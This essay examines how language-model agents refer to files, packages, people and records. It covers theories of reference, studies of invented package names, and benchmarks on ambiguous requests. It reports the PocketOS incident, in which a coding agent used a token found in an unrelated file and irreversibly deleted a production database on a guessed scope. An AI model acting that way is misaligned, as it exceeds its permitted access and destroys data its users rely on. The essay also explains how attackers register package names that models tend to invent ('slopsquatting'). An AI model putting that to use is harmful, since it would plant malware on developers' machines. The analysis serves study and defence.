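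Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that draws single words at random from its training text. Each word would still refer, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a fluke with no meaning as a whole. A program that replaces the name in an existing sentence with another name might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the grammatical structure that holds the words together. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models pass on a richer property, intelligibility, which a text has if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language.

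Wheeler objects in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that training only uses people's sentences as data about which words tend to follow which, and doesn't pass them on. On his view, this is like counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak support. The analogy also leaves out that training, unlike counting, reproduces how people use words. If the texts had used "Peano" for Dedekind, the model would now do so too. Wheeler accepts that a model's history matters, since he thinks an exact duplicate of a language model that came into existence by accident would not state truths.

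### What a history leaves unsettled

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag argues that a word's history doesn't generally settle what it refers to, even for people. To explain why "water" refers to one thing and not another, we need a relevant difference between the two. The word's history distinguishes H2O from Putnam's XYZ, because only H2O played a part in how people on Earth came to use the word. But it doesn't distinguish H2O from oxygen, since every sample of water that anyone ever named contained oxygen, which therefore played a part in that history too.

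Appealing to experts doesn't easily solve the problem. Chemists might use "water" only for pure H2O when they discuss science, but they also ask for glasses of water. Other speakers would have to defer to the scientific uses and ignore the rest, and Ostertag doubts that anyone can explain how they do so without mentioning those speakers' beliefs or abilities. Even in the laboratory, how pure a sample must be to count as water depends on the experiment.

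The objection applies to people as much as to models, so it can't show on its own that a model's words fail to refer. A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the people who established the word "water" meant the liquid and not its ingredients, and that models inherit that reference. The dispute then returns to what inheriting a reference requires. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have referential intentions, or if reference did not require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related complaint that if reference is neither direct acquaintance with a thing nor a bare chain of uses, the causal view doesn't fully explain what reference is.

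Baggio and Murphy reject the idea that words themselves refer. Following Strawson, they hold that people refer by using words. A shape in the sand and a phone message from Luke can give a reader exactly the same data. The only difference is that the reader suspects Luke meant something. On this internalist view, facts about a speaker's mind determine how words refer, and language models lack the mental structures that connect language with the world.

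They also argue that causal histories explain only a narrow class of words, because "democracy" can't be traced back to an object, and "here" refers to a place only if the speaker has a location. Koch extends his argument to words for natural and social kinds, such as "gold" and "money", but that doesn't cover words like "here".

Baggio and Murphy suggest that a model's text can be about something without referring to it. If a model summarises research on electrons, the summary is about electrons, and scientists can check whether it is accurate, even though neither the model nor its words refer to electrons. That may be enough for judging summaries, but an agent needs more, because an email can be about "Alex" and the launch without determining which Alex should receive it.

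### Grammar, language and design

Green thinks there is an easier route to reference than causal chains. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a particular language, in keeping with its grammar. Someone could perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka" knowing that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun and a verb, but not that it means "the dog barks". "Mbwa" would still refer to dogs. If dust happened to settle into the shape of that sentence, it would not form words. Models have learned a great deal of grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their usual meanings. This covers words such as "and" and "might" as well as names.

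Koch replies that a phatic act also requires an intention. A person who coughs and happens to make a noise like "go" hasn't uttered the English word. Green could adapt Koch's own argument and say that a model's design takes the place of this intention too. Koch's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose he utters a random name, "Buguhajorishka", and someone he has never heard of happens to have that name. He has followed the grammar of English but hasn't referred to that person, because knowing grammar can't connect a name with one individual.

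Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, returns to Donnellan's and Kripke's criticisms of description theories. Pepp's position is clearer in a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, which distinguishes two sources of meaning. On a subjectivist account, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. On a consumerist account, they get it from the language itself, whatever the user believes or intends. Pepp argues that human language gets meaning from both sources and a model's output only from the second. This explains well how "Peano" can name Peano in a model's output, but it explains less about "Alex", because English doesn't assign that name to any one person.

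Wheeler argues that a model's words get their meaning from its designers. On his account, a thermostat that displays the right temperature states a truth, although it intends nothing, because its makers designed it to do so. Similarly, developers designed ChatGPT to give true answers to questions. But they had no particular view about most of the people it mentions, so their general intention can't pick out one individual. Wheeler suggests that the model treats a name rather like a detailed description and uses the surrounding words to arrive at a likely bearer. A model without tools would therefore use names much as classical descriptivists thought everyone did.

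### Names that the model makes up

A model can invent a name and apparently use it to refer to something that has only just come into existence. The model can't have inherited the name's reference, because nobody used the name for that thing in the training text. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They raise it against bibliotechnism, their name for the view that language models are a technology for passing on human culture, like libraries, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

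If models did have such states, the problem would disappear, because a model could intend a new name to stand for a new thing. Lederman and Mahowald point to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. On this view, the system doesn't have to be conscious or contain a component that corresponds to a particular belief. An interpretationist would therefore count a model's successful use of new names as evidence that it has intentions, but the problem remains for anyone who thinks that intentions need more than well-explained behaviour.

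This matters for agents because they constantly name things. An agent asked to tidy some sales figures might write a script, save it as "clean_sales.py", store the results in a variable called "orders_by_region", and record the job in a database. It will use these names later in its notes and tool calls. The parts of each name are familiar, and other programmers may have used the same file name, but the name never referred to this file in the training text.

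Koch allows for such cases in principle. A model could introduce a name with a description, as Le Verrier may have done with "Neptune", even though it can't name a thing by pointing at it. Users could then pick up the name. There is a more ordinary explanation of how a file's name refers. When the agent calls the tool that creates the file, the file system binds the name to the file, much as a programming language binds a variable's name to a value. This binding works as a naming act whether or not the model intended anything. Other programs and the agent itself can then use the name to reach the same file until someone renames or replaces it.

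This explanation covers only names that some system has recorded. If the agent's notes mention "the cautious plan" or nickname a bug, no resolver connects those words to anything, so they need one of the philosophical answers. A recorded name can also misdescribe what it leads to. If the agent saves uncorrected figures as "clean_sales.csv", the name still leads to them.

### Information and selection

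Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, start from a model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, or vectors. They ask what could make such a state represent a dog or an election, and not just a pattern in text. They call the connection between a representation and the thing it represents referential grounding, and they give two conditions for it:

- the state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain;
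- evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

Text can satisfy the information condition because the people who wrote it live in the world and their writing reflects it. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books. For selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that companies use to make chatbots helpful and accurate. An answer's accuracy depends on how the world is, so if training preserves an internal state because it helps the model give true answers, training has selected that state for the information it carries. More tentatively, they suggest that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. Models that learn to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position of the pieces and affect the moves the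 models predict.

On this account, a name's history is not enough to make it refer. Suppose a person's name occurs in one line of the training text. The model's use of the name has a history that leads back to that person, as Mandelkern and Linzen require. But if no answer in training depended on facts about the person, training did not select anything in the model for carrying information about them. The account also implies that a language model doesn't gain new powers of reference just because its commands move a separate robot. It matters whether training shaped the model's own states according to how they contributed to successful action, as happens in newer robotic systems that learn from images, movements and language together.

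### What a tool result adds

Training connects a model to Peano through text people wrote in the past. That connection can't include anything that happened after training, and it mixes together people who share a common name. Green's example is the name "Aristotle", which the training text may use for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate. He accepts that the name will then be ambiguous in the model's output, and that there may be no fact about which man it names when the context doesn't help.

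When an agent looks up Alex Chen in a contact list, the tool result gives it a current causal link to one particular record, and through that record to one mailbox. A name learned in training doesn't provide such a link. The record is there because someone entered it for Chen, and if an administrator corrects the address, the next search returns the corrected one. The agent can also send a message to the address and receive a reply or a delivery failure. None of this requires Chen to have appeared in the training text.

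The link helps the causal accounts most. Koch, and Mandelkern and Linzen, no longer have to show that training preserves reference, because the address reached the agent through a few steps that someone could check. The agent copies the address from the tool's output, so it resembles Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier much more closely than a model that writes from memory does. Wheeler's objection to Koch also loses its force, since the agent isn't using the record as data about word sequences. Wheeler describes a very similar case, in which he and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account and their bank sends it automatic messages addressed to "Samuel". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, yet each message refers to one of them, because that man once filled in a form and meant himself.

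A mail system's rules only partly answer Ostertag's objection. They determine that an address leads to a mailbox, rather than to the disk that stores it or the company that owns it, which causal history alone could not do. But the address's history leads back to both Chen and Chen's job. If Chen leaves and a successor takes over the mailbox, that history doesn't show whether the address was for the person or the job.

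For Coelho Mollo and Millière, a tool result supplies information about a particular thing but not a history of selection. Like the robot body, a tool attached to a finished model doesn't provide that history. Training on tasks that succeed only if the agent acts on the right object could provide it, but would probably select for a general ability to follow whatever record a tool returns, not for any state that represents Chen. Coelho Mollo and Millière also leave open what would do the representing in such a system, which might be the model, the software around it, or the whole loop of tool calls over time.

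Tools make little difference to the remaining positions. A contact list doesn't supply the intentions that some people think reference requires. Baggio and Murphy could accept that an agent's clock and current folder give "now" and "here" something to pick out, and still deny that the agent's words refer. Green and Pepp hold that a model's words have their ordinary meanings with or without tools, but those meanings don't determine which Alex should get the email.

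The direction of the link also matters. On the causal view, an agent refers to someone by an email address only if the address reached the agent from the user or a record before the agent used it. In Koch's example, a random name that happens to match a stranger's doesn't refer to the stranger. If an agent makes up an email address that happens to be a stranger's, the mail system will still deliver the message, because it processes the address without regard to how the agent came to write it. A successful delivery therefore doesn't show that the agent had referred to anyone beforehand.

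## What goes wrong when an agent supplies an identifier from memory?

Software packages are the best-studied case of identifiers that a model writes without looking them up. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers share through a public registry. The largest registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. To install a package, a developer or an agent types a command such as "pip install requests", and the registry sends whatever package currently has that name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) notes that anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and that neither reviews a newcomer's upload.

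Models often write these commands from memory, and some of the names belong to no package. Researchers call such a name a package hallucination.

### How a model arrives at a name

A model builds a name from tokens, which are short pieces of text, and chooses each one by how well it follows the request and the tokens before it. Nothing in this process checks that the finished name exists. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads three packages from "@opentelemetry", a family that programmers use to monitor running software. Two of them exist, including "exporter-metrics-otlp-http", but the third, "exporter-trace-jaeger", does not. The invented name combines familiar terms in the same pattern as the real one. An exporter sends data elsewhere, a trace is one kind of data, and Jaeger is a program that displays traces, so the name is a good description of the package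 the code needed.

Churilov suggests that models also pick up wrong names from tutorials that call a package by an informal name. This can happen easily in Python because the name in a program's import line can differ from the name in the registry. For example, programs import one image library as "cv2", but its name in the registry is "opencv-python". Similarly, "google.protobuf" is a correct import path, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, point out that "google-protobuf" was not a valid name on PyPI. Import names and registry names belong to two namespaces in Saltzer's sense, and the model has used a name from one in the other. Because programmers do use such a name to talk about the package, a causal theorist could say that the model's word refers to the right package even though the registry has no entry for it.

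*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) examined how three small open models get from a description to a name. Each prompt described one of 200 ordinary concrete objects without using its name, then ended with "This object is called". The study compared the model's internal state at that point, before it had written any name, with its states after reading the correct name and each of ten other names of similar familiarity and length. The score was 1 if the correct name was the closest match, ½ if it came second, and so on, so chance would average about 0.27. At the best layer, the smallest model scored between 0.73 and 0.76, depending on the type of description, and the other two scored between 0.87 and 0.91.

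Other tests gave weaker results. Copying all the states for a description into a prompt with no description made the right name much more likely, but this is close to supplying the description itself. Copying only the last word's state, halfway through the model's layers, made the name at most about 1.16 times as likely as copying a state from an unrelated description did. The effect became large only in later layers. Another method, inserting the state into a new prompt and having the model put it into words, performed near chance. Cárdenas Piepereit makes no claim about what the states mean.

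Three-quarters of the way through the largest model, the description of a closely related object usually worked almost as well as the object's own description. The model's states at that point may carry the kind of object more clearly than the particular object. That may be enough to name a teapot, but it may not be enough to identify a package, because a registry can hold dozens of packages of the same kind. The study also used only common nouns, which the models had presumably met many times in training. It supports the idea that a description can lead a model towards a familiar name, but it doesn't test what happens when there is no familiar name to find.

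### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues carried out the first large study of invented package names, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and 576,000 code samples. Liu and colleagues report that 19.7% of the packages recommended in that study were invented, with 205,474 different names among them. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026. About half of the roughly 40,000 questions came from Stack Overflow, and language models had written the rest. Each model answered each question once, giving 199,840 answers. Churilov extracted the package names and, in November, checked them against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if no package had it when the model wrote it, even if somebody registered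 it later. Earlier versions of the study had counted some correct import names as invented, and removing these and other errors lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

The corrected figures show the percentage of all package mentions that were invented:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 |
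| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 |

These rates are close to those of the best commercial models of 2024. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer does much worse than the others. Between 2.15% and 3.39% of answers contained at least one invented name.

Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, whereas Spracklen and colleagues had found worse results in JavaScript. Churilov suggests that models may do worse in Python because its packages follow several naming styles and often have different names from the modules inside them, which gives a model more ways to make a plausible mistake.

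The five models invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. By Churilov's counts, those 104 made up about 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half of the 104 differ by a single character from the name of a registered package. An attacker can exploit this repetition by questioning the models to find the common names and then registering them. Churilov estimates that a search on the scale of the study costs about $1,160, and one registration could reach people who use models from four companies.

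The study measures what models write from memory. An agent that searched the registry first might avoid most of these errors, but Churilov did not test such agents. Spracklen and colleagues had already published the questions, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the error rates look too low.

### When a stranger registers the name

An invented package name does little harm while nobody has registered it. The installation fails because the registry has no such package, and the agent can try something else. If somebody then registers the name, the same command succeeds and installs that person's code. Registering a malicious package under a name that models are likely to invent is called slopsquatting.

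People had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was an empty package that its publisher described as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. An AI model could also register such a name, since Claude Mythos 5 has published a package. The models in the study also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study began and that the registries had since taken down.

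In April, Churilov had accidentally made public the list of 104 names common to all the models. One of them was later registered, as were 24 of the 2,178 other names, or about 1% of each group. This is only weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe, because the comparison could have detected only a rise to about 10% or more.

In Kripke's picture, someone first names a thing and people then pass the name on. With an invented package name, the model uses the name first, and a stranger gives that name to a package months later. No chain leads back from the model's use to the stranger's package, so the model was not referring to that package when it wrote the name. Kripke made a similar argument about unicorns. He held that digging up the bones of an animal that fitted every description in the legend would not show that the legend had been about that animal, because the animal might have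 no connection with how the legend arose.

For a descriptivist, the model refers to the one package that fits the description the model associates with the name, such as "sends traces to Jaeger", even if the name is wrong. This may be the most natural way to describe a small spelling mistake. But an attacker can write a package that does everything its name suggests and also steals passwords. If no other package does the same job, the attacker's package fits the description, yet the user would hardly accept that they had asked for it.

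The registry only compares strings and returns the package bound to the one it receives, so a lookup can work correctly without fixing an error in the name. Someone who later examines the agent's records can trace the code on the machine to the download, the download to the registry, and the registry's answer to the install command. They can't trace it any further, because the model supplied the name in that command from memory.

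An agent can get a more reliable name from the user, the project's list of required packages, or the documentation of the software it wants to use. It can also search the registry by description and read about the results before choosing one. The source must itself identify the right package, and a tutorial that repeats an informal name may not. Even a name the agent learned correctly can later refer to something else, but that is not a fault in the agent's memory.

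### Restricting a model to names that exist

Liu and colleagues' system, PackMonitor, prevents a model from writing an unregistered package name after an install command. It uses a list of the 706,618 names on PyPI at the time of the study. PackMonitor acts only after the model has written "pip install" in a block of code. It then allows a token only if the letters so far, including that token, begin a name on the list, and it lets the model end the name only when the whole name is on the list.

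A model normally gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. PackMonitor sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity. For an allowed token v, the probability becomes

exp(score of v) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all allowed tokens,

and for every other token it is zero. The model cannot produce an unlisted name, however strongly it favours one.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. It cut the share of recommended packages that were invented from between 3.25% and 8.39% to zero, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. Retraining the models on correct examples had been less effective. In a separate test, retraining reduced one model's rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 2.66%, but that model's score on a general coding test fell from 72.6% to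 45.7%. Retrieving valid names and adding them to the prompt helped some models only a little and slightly raised the rate for one. A model can therefore still write a name from memory when its prompt contains a reliable source.

The result of zero follows from how PackMonitor works, since the study counts a name as invented only if it is not on the list. It doesn't show that the models chose the right packages. Suppose a model needs the package "protobuf" but has already written "google-". PackMonitor blocks the ending "protobuf", and the model can't go back, so it has to finish with a listed name that begins with "google-". It might write "google-auth", a real package for logging in to Google's services. The agent would then install the wrong package without getting an error, whereas trying to install "google-protobuf" would have failed visibly. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often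 this happens. The models still recommended many packages, and one recommended about 50% more than before.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the list and covers only whether a name is valid. If an attacker has registered an invented name, the next update of the list will include it. A company could instead supply a list of packages its staff have approved. That would keep out the attacker's package, though the agent could still choose the wrong approved package.

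Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, give some idea of how many suspicious package names already exist. They gave a small model 300 requests, more than a third of them written to provoke mistakes, and passed its failures to a larger model. Their detector flagged 179 of the resulting package names. Half of these were already on PyPI, so a check for existence would have let them through. But the detector is a classifier that relies mainly on how many people maintain a package and whether it links to a code repository. The most frequent of the registered names, with 36 flags, was "pil". Correct code imports the image library Pillow as "PIL", which differs only in capitalization, and the detector reads import lines as well as install commands. Many of the flags may therefore come from correct code. It would still be dangerous for an agent to read such a line and install "pil" when it needs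 "Pillow".

### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can also have a real identifier but guess what it refers to. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

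The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a command to delete the volume whose ID began with "3d2c42fb". That volume held the production data, which PocketOS's customers depended on. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that Railway has since recovered the data.

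A volume ID is a long string with no recognisable words, so a model could hardly make up a working one the way it makes up a package name. The agent must have found the ID somewhere, though neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says where. But it apparently made its own assumption about the ID's scope. It later explained that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only".

Railway distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which its *Manage Volumes with the Public API* defines as a "volume in a specific environment", such as staging or production. A reply in the Railway forum thread *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently* explains that creating a volume without naming an environment creates only "the volume concept". The agent's command likewise contained a volume ID but no environment, so nothing in it limited the deletion to staging. Ostertag's problem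 about water and oxygen arises in practice here, because the same piece of storage can be the whole volume or its instance in one environment. Which of them the ID refers to depends on Railway's rules, which the agent needed to look up.

The same documentation describes how to list a project's volumes and get the details of an instance. If the agent had queried which environments the ID belonged to, the result should have included production. The published accounts don't establish whether staging and production shared the volume or the ID belonged to production alone, but the query should have exposed the mistake either way. It would have returned facts about the object with that ID, which the agent could have compared with the description "staging volume". A description is much more useful for checking an identifier in this way than for producing one.

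The documentation also warned that deletion was permanent. Another customer had deleted a volume with the same command eleven days earlier and asked whether Railway could recover the data. In the thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the command deleted a volume immediately, with no grace period. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours. A token limited to staging should also have blocked the deletion of production data, even if the agent was wrong about the ID. Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited. Abdelwahab replied that tokens for a single project or environment existed, but that the process for creating them did not make the choice clear.

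Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the answer as a confession. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quoted the answer and concluded that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong. The answer is poor evidence of what the model had computed before the deletion. The model wrote it afterwards, in reply to a question that implied it was at fault, and could draw on a conversation that presumably included the command and its result. The answer begins with what looks like one of the project's rules, an instruction in capitals never to guess. Anyone who read the same material could have concluded that the agent guessed.

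Some of the confession can be checked against other records. Crane and Abdelwahab both published the command, which named no environment. A full log of the session would confirm or refute the agent's statements that it did not read the documentation or check the ID, because those are claims about its actions. The log could not confirm that the agent assumed the deletion would affect only staging, since the agent may never have considered production at all.

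## What does an agent do when a description fits two things?

A search can work correctly and still not identify which record the agent should use. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the airline has two passengers with that name. Each reservation has a valid number, so the agent could cancel either one without getting an error.

### Right tool, wrong target

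Suresh Babu and Indukuri separate the choice of tool from the choice of target. An agent's tool is correct if it performs the kind of action the user asked for, and its target is correct if it is the person or thing the user intended. They call a wrong-target action an entity binding failure, which occurs when

tool used = tool required, but object acted on ≠ object intended.

When a request mentions several things, an agent fails if it misidentifies any one of them. For example, it might send the right Alex the wrong launch document. A test that checked only which tool the agent chose would count this as a success.

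The study used 60 invented office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. Five models attempted each task under six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. Four of the methods required the agent to act, and differed in which tools or candidate records they showed it. No run used the wrong tool, but between 24.0% and 26.0% of the runs under these four methods ended with an action on the wrong target. Retrieving a list of candidates for the agent made no difference to this rate.

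The other two methods added a binding check. In principle, such a check scores how well each candidate fits the request, and the agent acts only if the best score is high enough and clearly higher than the next. If Alex Chen scores 0.9 and Alex Kumar scores 0.3, the agent sends the email, but if Kumar scores 0.85, it asks which Alex the user meant. In the study, the prompt instructed the model to make this comparison, and the stricter method also required it to record evidence for its choice.

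Both checks eliminated wrong-target actions, but they also led the agent to complete far fewer tasks. In 300 runs without a check, the simplest method completed 222 correctly and acted on the wrong target in 78. Over the same number of runs, the more lenient check completed 95 and did not act in the other 205, and the stricter one completed 78. Only 25 of the runs in which the agent did not act were on tasks that nobody could have resolved without asking. The agent might have completed many of the others if a user had answered its question, but the study measured only its first decision.

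About five in six of the simplest method's errors came from two kinds of task. It always chose the wrong calendar event when the right one depended on its timing. It also always failed when the request was truly ambiguous, because the study counted any action on such a task as wrong and the method gave the agent no way to ask for clarification. It made no errors on tasks with similar customer accounts or several versions of a document. A different mix of tasks would therefore have given a different error rate, and Suresh Babu and Indukuri warn against reading theirs as an estimate for agents in use. Since the agents had to act, the rate also doesn't show whether they would have asked if they could.

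### What "the reservation" takes for granted

The word "the" in "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" suggests that there is only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Russell's analysis, this is part of what a sentence with "the" means. On that analysis, "The reservation is for Tuesday" is false if there are two.

P. F. Strawson disagreed with Russell in *On Referring* (1950). Lecture notes by Cohen (2008) explain the dispute with the sentence "The king of France is bald". Russell held that the sentence entails that there is a king of France, while Strawson held that it only presupposes this, meaning that the speaker takes it for granted without stating it. In Strawson's view, if the presupposition fails, the speaker has said nothing true or false.

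Strawson's account is easier to apply to requests. The user assumes that there is only one reservation and asks the agent to cancel it. If uniqueness were part of the request, the user would be asking the agent to make sure that there was exactly one reservation and that it was cancelled. Deleting a spare reservation would then be a step towards carrying out the request.

People also use "the" when they know that many things fit. *Incomplete Descriptions* (Vergauwen and Lam, 2002) introduces the problem with Strawson's example, "The table is covered with books". According to *Descriptions and Presuppositions*, Strawson's speaker presupposes that exactly one thing of the kind described is salient, meaning that it stands out in the situation. Two people in a room can see which table stands out, but an agent searching a passenger database has no such cue when two reservations match the name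 equally well.

The user may still have a particular reservation in mind and use the description to refer to it, as Donnellan described in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*. A reservation can then fit the user's words completely without being the one the user means.

Listeners normally accept a presupposition that is new to them. If a colleague says "I have to collect my sister", they accept that the colleague has a sister without asking for proof. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that a listener supplies the missing assumption "provided that nobody objects". *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents by treating a tool result as a possible objection. Once a search returns two matching reservations, the agent can no longer assume that there is only one.

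### When an agent may act

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a rule, the look-or-ask standard. An agent may act only if every claim that the action rests on meets one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- the agent has seen that the claim is true, for example because a search that lists every match returned one;
- the agent has asked the user, who has settled the question in favour of the action or told the agent to go ahead anyway;
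- the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

If a result shows two matches, the claim that only one reservation fits is false. The agent may then open the other reservation to see how the two differ, or ask the user straight away.

The look-or-ask standard doesn't depend on how likely a second match is, so an agent whose search returns only the first match must ask every time, because the search doesn't show whether there are others. That seems reasonable before an irreversible cancellation, but users would soon tire of it if most of their requests were for things with unique names. Other researchers have proposed weighing the value of a question against the trouble of asking it, which would let an agent skip the question when a passenger has a very unusual name.

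### A count and a list

Zhao and colleagues tested agents on 16 request templates, each with a small invented database. The agent had tools to search, to open a record by its number, and to take one action it could not undo. The system prompt stated only the agent's role, such as travel assistant. Each agent attempted every template five times under each condition, making 80 runs per condition. When two records matched, they had the same name but different numbers and details, and nothing in the request favoured either, so the agent should not have acted at all.

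The researchers varied what the search returned. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agents acted. The first column of figures is the average for 36 earlier agents, and the others are for the newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026.

| Search result | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record matches | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
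| Two match; first one only | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| First one, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| First one, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| First one, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both listed | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either a count or a full list shows that two reservations match, but the earlier agents acted far more often when given a count. With a count, 23 of the 36 agents acted in more than half of their runs, compared with six with a list. Some of the 36 rarely acted even when only one record matched. Among 18 that nearly always acted on a single match, the average rate of acting on two matches was 65% with a count and 24% with a list.

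Most of the agents correctly reported the number of reservations when asked, and some mentioned it in their reasoning but acted anyway, so they had not simply overlooked it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar pattern in question answering. Models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but they rarely asked for clarification, and giving them retrieved documents made them ask even less.

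Reading the other record seems to matter more than knowing that it exists. When told that two reservations matched, an agent could see the other one by searching once more. Earlier agents acted in 8.4% of the runs in which they searched again, and in 73.9% of the runs in which they didn't. Part of this difference may arise because cautious agents are more likely both to look and to hold back. But gpt-oss-120b changed in the same way when Zhao and colleagues raised only its reasoning effort. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of runs in which it opened the other record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%. It still nearly always acted when only one record matched.

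Agents in use may rarely take that extra step. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, studied logs from software that connects coding agents to outside services. When the software cut a long result short, no agent ever asked for the next part. This finding comes only from their own software's logs and may not hold for the newest models. In a separate test of five models, they reordered search results so that the file the model needed came first in at least 70% of tasks, up from 50%. No model's accuracy changed by as much as three percentage points. Models could find the right file anywhere in the part they read, so accuracy depended mainly on whether that part included the file.

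The newest models in Zhao and colleagues' study opened the other reservation in every run with a count, and never canceled either one. Claude Opus 5.5 described both and asked, "Which one should I cancel?"

Recent models ask less reliably in other settings. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents first-person video, such as smart glasses might record, and had them carry out that person's requests on copies of shopping, video and map websites. In 28 tasks the request could refer to more than one thing in the video, and the agent could ask which. None of the six main models asked in more than one of these tasks while the video was playing. The researchers reviewed 78 successful runs by four of the models and found that in 69 the agent had chosen while at least two candidates were still plausible.

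GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded in 23 of the 28 tasks and asked a question in only one. That is much better than chance, so something in the video or on the website probably made the intended object stand out. Such tasks also involve actions that people can easily reverse, like adding a product to a cart. But this benchmark scores only the final result, so a correct guess earns the same score as a choice the agent had grounds for.

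### What the user adds

Users sometimes say outright that only one thing fits their description. When the request ended with "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", the 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on a single record acted more often even though the count of reservations was two. Their average rose from 65% to 78% of runs. GLM-4.7 changed most. Adding the sentence raised the share of runs in which it acted from 9% to 95%, and lowered the share in which it opened the other reservation from 79% to 5%.

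Zhao and colleagues found the opposite effect when users made a false claim about the record they wanted the agent to act on. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said "It is empty", but the folder's record showed one item. The 27 agents that reliably acted when such claims were true acted an average of 28% of the time with the false claim and 67% without it. The results were almost the same whether the search counted the item or listed it. They suggest that earlier agents check what a user says about the record to be acted on, but trust what the user says about other records unless they can see them. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of tasks also differed in wording and subject. The newest models never acted on a false claim of either kind.

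Making the action reversible did not solve the problem either. Thirteen earlier agents repeated some of the tasks with a tool for undoing the action. Several then acted more often, which the standard allows if the agent tells the user about the doubt. But of the 12 agents that acted after a count of two matches, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs.

### Why caution can't replace information

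When the search returned only the first match, every model acted about as often with two matching records as with one. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can do better if nothing it can look up differs between the two situations. An agent's next step depends on what it has read so far, so if it reads the same things in both situations, it has the same probability of acting before asking its first question.

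Suppose 100 passengers each ask an agent to cancel a reservation. Ninety have names that are unique on the airline's list, and ten share theirs with one other passenger. The search always returns a single reservation. If the agent cancels 80% of the time and otherwise asks, it will on average cancel for 72 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. If the search is equally likely to return either namesake's reservation, about four of those eight cancellations will be wrong.

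A warning in the system prompt might halve the rate at which the agent acts. It would then act on 36 of the 90 clear requests and 4 of the 10 ambiguous ones, and make about two wrong cancellations. The warning would prevent about two mistakes, but the agent would question 36 more passengers whose requests were clear. To prevent all four mistakes, the agent would have to question everyone. If the search also returned the number of matches, the agent could act on all 90 clear requests and question only the other ten passengers.

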